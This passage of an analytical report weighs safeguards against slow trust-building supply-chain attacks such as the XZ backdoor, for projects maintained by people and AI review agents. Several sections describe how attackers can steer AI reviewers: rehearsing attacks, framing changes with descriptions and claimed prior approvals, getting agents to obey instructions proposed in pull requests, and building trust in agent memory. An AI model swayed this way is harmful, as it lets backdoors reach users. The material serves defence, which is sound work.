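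An attacker may only need to complain to such an owner that the agent keeps blocking harmless test files and suggest an exception, without asking for release rights straight away. With a false-alarm rate of 17%, honest contributors would be making the same complaint, so the request would look reasonable. The owner might also know the attacker mainly through the agent's favourable reviews, and have less direct experience of the attacker than Collin had of Tan.

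There is a good case that this is still an improvement, because an owner who makes three important decisions a year can spend a week on each and consult someone, which is impossible with three hundred patches. But this helps only if the owner treats the decisions as important, and a tired volunteer may see them as the last chores the agent hasn't taken over.

Some attackers will still target people when an AI agent maintains the code. Someone who wants to get a single flawed patch merged will target the agent if its approval is enough. But an attacker who wants lasting control will target whoever can grant it, and that will be a person unless the owner has given the agent that power.

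### A verdict for each role

An AI adviser, whose comments the maintainer can ignore, probably makes a project harder to groom. It shortens the backlog that attackers can use to pressure the maintainer, and it may catch flaws that a person would miss. Good evidence shows that models find real flaws, but the effect on grooming is an inference from the XZ attack. The advantage could disappear if the maintainer stopped reading changes the adviser had approved.

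Requiring an AI agent's review makes deception harder if a person must also approve the change, because the attacker has to get past both. If the agent's approval replaces the person's, the project becomes less vulnerable to nagging but more vulnerable to attackers who can rehearse the attack beforehand. The evidence for this is moderate, since several studies test single pull requests or short series, but none covers months of contact.

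An AI agent that is the sole maintainer is probably an easier target than a competent person with enough time, at least if the attacker rehearses the attack. It may still be a harder target than an exhausted volunteer if the attacker relies on pressure. The evidence that models share mistakes is fairly strong, though little of it comes from code review. The overall judgement has much weaker support, because no public case exists of an attacker spending months winning over an agent that ran a project alone.

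## Safeguards for projects run by people and AI agents

A slow trust-building attack has to get through several steps, from the first patches to a release that users install. A project can stop it at any step without knowing what the contributor intends.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* divides the XZ attack into five stages and considers which well-known safeguards might have interrupted it. The paper calls its analysis preliminary, so the verdicts in the table also draw on investigators' later findings.

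| Step | Safeguard | Would it have stopped the XZ attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning trust | Limits on strangers' pull requests, or a rule that somebody must vouch for them | No |
| Pressing a tired maintainer | Paid time, or help from experienced developers | Perhaps, because Collin would have needed Tan less |
| Gaining rights | Approval from someone outside the project | Perhaps, but Tan's record was good |
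| Gaining rights | An identity check | Perhaps, unless a real programmer was willing to pass it |
| Hiding the code | Test files that a readable script generates | It would have forced the attacker to hide the code elsewhere |
| Publishing the code | Release archives built from the public repository | Yes, in the form the attack took |
| Publishing the code | Reproducible builds alone | No |
| Publishing the code | Signed provenance | Only if distributions had refused releases without it |
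| Publishing the code | A second person who compares each archive with the repository | Probably |
| Using the backdoor | Running liblzma in a separate, restricted process | Probably, because the code would not have been inside OpenSSH |

### Limits on what strangers can send

In February 2026, GitHub (2026) added a setting that lets a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators. In June, GitHub (2026) added a less restrictive option that lets projects cap how many pull requests each person without write access can have open at once. The cap includes pull requests that an AI agent opens for someone but excludes drafts. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any other rights.

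The evidence that caps help is mostly praise from early users. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open source agent project, as saying the cap has "helped us want to review pull requests again". A cap takes minutes to set up, though it can make a keen newcomer wait. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told fellow developers of the mapping software GRASS that he had left the exemption list empty, so the cap would still apply if somebody stole a close collaborator's account.

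A cap on pull requests would hardly slow a patient attacker. Collin merged only four of Tan's patches in the first six months. The agent Kai Gritun opened barely more than one pull request per project, and GitHub acknowledges that a cap within one project doesn't limit activity spread across many. GitHub also plans to let projects automatically exempt contributors who have an earlier merged pull request, an old enough account or membership of an organisation. Tan would have met all three conditions by late 2022. Exempting someone from a cap does little harm, but the same signals would be a poor basis for granting rights, now that merged patches take so little effort to produce.

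Other projects require an introduction first. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released a tool for this in February 2026. *Vouch*, which he wrote as mitchellh, describes a list of people whom a project's members have vouched for or denounced. Automated checks can close pull requests from anyone who has not been vouched for. In Hashimoto's own projects, newcomers only have to introduce themselves and say how they would like to contribute, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Being vouched for does not give anyone the right to merge code.

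This is an easy way to discourage people who send code without reading it, but nobody appears to have measured how well it works. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a copy of the tool's documentation, calls the tool experimental and describes how projects can reuse each other's lists. Sharing lists saves honest contributors from introducing themselves to each project, but it also means an attacker only has to satisfy the least careful project in the group.

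### Rules on AI-written contributions

When maintainers flagged or closed the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, they most often cited a breach of the project's AI policy, which was the reason given for 141 of them. These policies vary widely.

Some projects, including the Python package click, ban AI-generated contributions altogether, and the code-hosting site Codeberg recently banned them in its terms of service. A ban gives volunteers a simple rule and spares them from reviewing code that its sender may not understand, but it is hard to enforce. Maintainers turned away 117 pull requests where the only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and automated tools turned away another 54 for the same reason. Such guesses will sometimes exclude honest contributors, and a careful attacker can make AI-written code look human-written.

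Some projects restrict AI contributions in ways meant to keep the useful ones. Hugging Face's transformers library doesn't allow AI for a person's first contribution, which lets maintainers see what newcomers can do themselves. Typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, accepts AI-written code but requires a person to write the description. Pip-tools, which manages Python packages, forbids automatically submitted pull requests. Like matplotlib's rule, these rules make somebody responsible for the change, but they are hard to enforce because a language model can write a description that sounds human.

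Maintainers of the trading program freqtrade ask contributors to disclose AI use. This lets reviewers decide how closely to check the code and doesn't punish people for using a common tool. But disclosure can count against a contributor, since maintainers merge labelled AI work less often. Few contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed AI use at the start, and only another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked, though more careful contributors may be more likely to disclose it.

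None of these policies would have excluded Tan, who could have followed them all. They help only indirectly against a slow attack, by reducing the time maintainers spend on worthless pull requests and leaving them more time for the rest.

### Help for tired maintainers

Paying maintainers is the most obvious remedy for exhaustion. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* argues that maintainers with a secure income have more time for review, have less reason to hand sensitive tasks to people they can't fully trust, and are more expensive to bribe. The argument is convincing but hard to test. Messieh (2024), in *O$$ security*, looked for a correlation between funding and security practices, but studies like this can't easily show whether funding improves security or well-run projects attract funding.

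The Linux Foundation, which hosts Linux and many other projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for open source security. In October 2026, the software company Sentry pledged $1 million to maintainers, foundations and critical dependencies, according to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026). The same month, the Dutch foundation NLnet (2026) announced grants to 47 projects. Many of these grants fund new work, such as a wind turbine design and circuit-board simulation, and don't help people who are struggling to maintain old libraries.

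At $60 an hour, one paid day a week costs about $25,000 a year. If all the money went on pay, Sentry's pledge would fund that day for 40 maintainers for a year, and the Linux Foundation's grants would fund it for 500, roughly one maintainer for each dependency of an average cloud workload. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning that coding tools are adding review work while many projects lack reliable funding. Reliability matters because a one-year grant would have run out before Tan's campaign was half over.

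Companies can also lighten maintainers' workload. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That is still about 16 reports per project, but the maintainers didn't have to sort through the false findings.

Help with handovers would address what happened to Collin more directly. A foundation or Linux distribution could keep a few experienced developers available to look after a project while its maintainer rests or looks for a successor. Collin would then have had an alternative to relying on Tan or carrying on alone. The helpers would need time to learn each project, and somebody would have to pay them. They would also become attractive targets, since each would hold rights in several projects.

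A shared, private place to report pressure would cost much less. The OpenJS Foundation noticed similar pressure on several projects in 2024, which a lone maintainer could hardly have done. Whoever received the reports could check whether the same new accounts were pressing several projects and compare their behaviour with the warning signs in the OpenJS alert. Maintainers would also have someone to talk to before they gave in. The reports should stay private because many of the people reported will be honest but impatient users.

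### Deciding who gains rights

Granting rights one at a time did not stop Tan, because each new right made the next seem natural. Staged access works better if each right requires a new reason and expires unless somebody renews it. The drawback is that a maintainer who keeps the release rights also has to keep making the releases.

A second approver can help with changes of ownership, but only if that person is independent. XZ had a similar check in March 2023, when Tan asked to become the main contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. Collin approved the change and confirmed that Tan was a co-maintainer. Tan's standing in XZ then helped get a change approved at OSS-Fuzz. When Tan asked in July to switch off ifunc in the tests, a bot labelled the request as ready to merge because Tan was now a listed contact with a history of contributions, and someone at OSS-Fuzz quickly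 approved it.

The second approver should therefore be someone the newcomer hasn't been helping. The Tor anonymity network goes further and lets a small group of people whom its community knows personally decide by majority which computers belong to the network. Geomys, an organisation of professional maintainers, applies the same idea to account recovery by having a colleague review the circumstances before a maintainer uses a weaker recovery method. Many solo maintainers have no such colleague, so a foundation or package registry would have to supply one. An easier substitute is to announce a planned handover and wait a month for objections.

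#### Identity checks and anonymous contributors

Debian's maintainers meet newcomers and check an identity document before signing their cryptographic keys. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes a similar rule for the Linux kernel, whose developers need signatures from two other developers. The rule makes fake identities harder to use, but the signatures make public who knows whom, and one person maintains the collection of keys by hand. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* suggests checking identity when a contributor becomes a maintainer, perhaps through the European Union's system for proving identity online, so most contributors would never need to be checked.

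People have good reasons to object even to that. Maintainers of privacy software may face punishment if a hostile government learns their names. At the US government summit that Hamer and colleagues describe, participants reported that some organisations check the identity of every maintainer whose software they use, while others considered identity the antithesis of open source. The second group preferred to judge a project by its visible history, but Tan's history was excellent until 2024.

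Cryptography may offer a way to prove that developers are real people without building a central identity database. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, asked for this in 2024, citing XZ. The resulting design uses personhood credentials, which let someone prove that they are a unique person without revealing who they are. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) presented the idea in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* at a kernel conference in Prague in October.

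Credential checks would make it harder for one person to pose as both Tan and Kumar, though a real person could still lend or sell a credential. A project that can't use these checks can still accept anonymous patches but reserve release rights for people someone has met.

### Making releases match the public code

GitHub automatically packs a repository's code into an archive when a maintainer marks a new version. For XZ, this archive did not contain the trigger, because Tan had set the project's version control system to ignore the altered script and included the script only in archives uploaded separately.

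Few distribution packages relied on the automatic archives in 2024. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on, and found that only 10 used these archives. For nine others, the researchers couldn't tell where the code had come from. Switching takes some effort because many older projects generate build scripts before each release. The automatic archives also lack a maintainer's signature, so users have to trust the hosting site. As a compromise, a public automated process could generate the scripts and the archive, letting anyone inspect the instructions it followed.

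A build is reproducible if everyone who starts with the same source gets exactly the same program. Independent builders can then compare results to detect a build server that has secretly altered its output. This comparison would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the source archive already contained it and every honest builder would have reproduced it.

Signed provenance is a signed record of where a file came from, including which service built it, from what source and with what instructions. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes SLSA, a standard format for these records, and Sigstore, which lists signatures in a public log. A maintainer can watch such a log for releases they didn't make. A provenance requirement could have helped with XZ, because an archive from Tan's own computer would have had no record of a public build. Tan was entitled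 to sign the archive, so an ordinary signature would not have helped.

These records take work to produce. Participants at the summit named in-toto, a framework for making them, as an example of a tool that exists but isn't usable. One participant said some companies were releasing their products as open source just to avoid the requirement.

Automation can also introduce mistakes. Npm's Trusted Publishing lets a project's build process publish packages without a long-lived token like the one the axios attackers stole. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that npm tied this permission to a repository's name instead of its permanent identifier. The flaw left more than 1,500 packages vulnerable until GitHub fixed it in October, almost four months after the security company Bloom reported it.

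Requiring two people for each release is simpler. One builds the archive, and the other rebuilds it or compares it with the repository before the registry publishes it. Collin made such a comparison once, for version 5.4.5. Tan had built five archives before 5.6.0, so checking all six would probably have taken Collin a few hours. The rule fails if the second person approves without checking the archive, or if both accounts belong to the same attacker. Identity checks are therefore especially useful for the people who approve releases.

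#### Waiting and containment

Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install a new version. The package tool pnpm has a setting for this, and a summit participant mentioned delays of a day to several weeks. A one-day delay would have protected users from the harmful axios releases but not from the XZ backdoor, which stayed undiscovered for more than a month. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime. Still, a delay is worth considering for AI agents, which install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, according to the Bloom research that Adebayo reports.

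Enyedi proposes a stricter rule that would let AI agents assemble software only from components that people have reviewed and certified. This would slow the spread of a bad release, but reviewing would take a great deal of expert time, and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on XZ's libraries alone. A certifier could also have been as impressed by Tan as Collin was.

If a backdoor still gets through, containment can limit the damage. Android runs the code that decodes video in a separate process with few permissions, and programs could do the same with compression libraries. The separation makes programs slightly slower, but the larger drawback is that programmers currently have to design it for each case.

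### Looking for suspicious patterns

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a system that would record who changes which files, who talks to whom and in what tone. If a developer's influence over a file and relationships with colleagues both changed sharply, the system would select that file for intensive security tests.

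An analysis of XZ found that Tan's commits changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with 47 for Collin's. Tan's influence over the code, measured from the network of authors and files, peaked around the time of the malicious commits. Tan's writing on GitHub divided most clearly into two styles, which might mean that two people used the account.

This is weak evidence for a detector, because the researchers already knew whom to look for. Translations inflated Tan's line counts, and one person can write differently when announcing a release than when answering a complaint. Welsh and colleagues note that Tan's harmless commits sometimes came at odd hours too. They ran no trial and measured no false-alarm rate. Each project would also first have to establish what counts as normal.

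*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) gives some idea of how many false alarms to expect. It compared XZ with 19 similar projects and searched for people who had begun merging their own unreviewed pull requests soon after arriving. Of 1,996 people who had opened pull requests, 40 had merged their own without review at some point. After Nealon excluded long-standing contributors and a few odd cases, four people remained, including Tan.

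The other three appeared innocent. One had taken over a project after meeting its former maintainer in person, another had contributed for years under a different email address, and the third seemed to work for the same company as the project's maintainer. Three false alarms in 19 projects would mean about 1,600 in 10,000 similar projects. The real rate could be higher, because Nealon chose the filters after seeing the data.

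A second search, for people who had written an unusually large share of a project's code in a short time, also returned Tan and three others. Only Tan and the volunteer who had taken over after a meeting in person appeared in both results. Combining the searches removed most of the false alarms, but the one that remained was an honest handover, which is what a slow trust-building attack imitates.

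The search can, however, give early warning. Tan first merged an unreviewed pull request in December 2022, fourteen months before the backdoored release. A warning then could have prompted someone to check how XZ made its releases, though it would not have justified an accusation. Nealon warns against assuming malice, partly because many contributors have good reasons to use an alias.

### Extra limits for AI agents

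An AI agent needs the same safeguards as a person with the same permissions. A project can also impose limits on an agent that would be unreasonable for a person, such as erasing its memory or hiding contributors' names from it. Nobody has tested these limits against a campaign lasting months, so the evidence for them comes from shorter experiments and a few real attacks.

Narrow permissions are the safeguard with the best evidence. They limited the possible damage at ambient-code, whereas Cline's agent shared temporary files with the release process. An agent that reads strangers' text should therefore run separately from anything that builds or publishes software, and have its own credentials. This takes some time to set up, and a person then has to do any work the agent isn't permitted to do.

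The agent should also be unable to change who has access. It can summarise a contributor's work for the owner, who makes the decision from a separate account. Most small projects face such decisions only a few times a year, so this adds little work. The restriction also has to cover indirect ways of changing access. For example, one of Vouch's automated tools accepts endorsements by default from anyone with triage rights, so an AI agent trusted only to sort bug reports could vouch for strangers.

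Contributors shouldn't be able to edit the agent's instructions. On GitHub, a project owner can require a particular person's approval before anyone merges changes to chosen files, including AGENTS.md and the build scripts. That isn't enough for Copilot's reviewer, which may follow proposed instructions before anybody approves them. The safest approach is to load instructions only from the main branch. If a tool doesn't allow that, a person should look at any pull request that changes the instructions before the agent does.

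An agent's memory needs a regular reset and a log that the owner can read. If an agent forgot everything after 28 days, its notes could never contain more than four weeks of a contributor's good work, and Tan needed over a year to gain commit access. But the agent would also forget suspicious patches and useful facts about the project. A sensible compromise is to keep verified facts about the code, delete opinions of people, and store patches rejected for security problems in a separate record for the owner. An attacker can escape that record by changing accounts, but then has to build trust again from the beginning.

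To reduce the effect of framing, an agent can review the code twice. In the first review, it sees the change and the rest of the project, but not the description, the author's name or earlier approvals. It records any security problems, then reads the description and checks whether the code does what the author says. Claims of earlier approval misled weaker agents in the tests by Melo and colleagues, and this order keeps such claims out of the security judgement. Comments inside the code can still mislead the agent, and without the description it may object to harmless changes more often. One of the ambient-code reviews cost $0.39, so a second review of 100 similar pull requests would cost about $39.

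A project that can afford two reviewers should use models from different developers, though their mistakes will still overlap. It also has to decide what happens when they disagree. If either can block a change, and each wrongly objects to 17% of harmless changes, together they would block about 31% of them if their false alarms were independent, and fewer if they tended to make the same mistakes. Honest contributors would soon ask for exceptions, and a busy owner might grant them. A different kind of check, such as Foreman's limits on which files a build may open, may be a better use of the money than a second reviewer.
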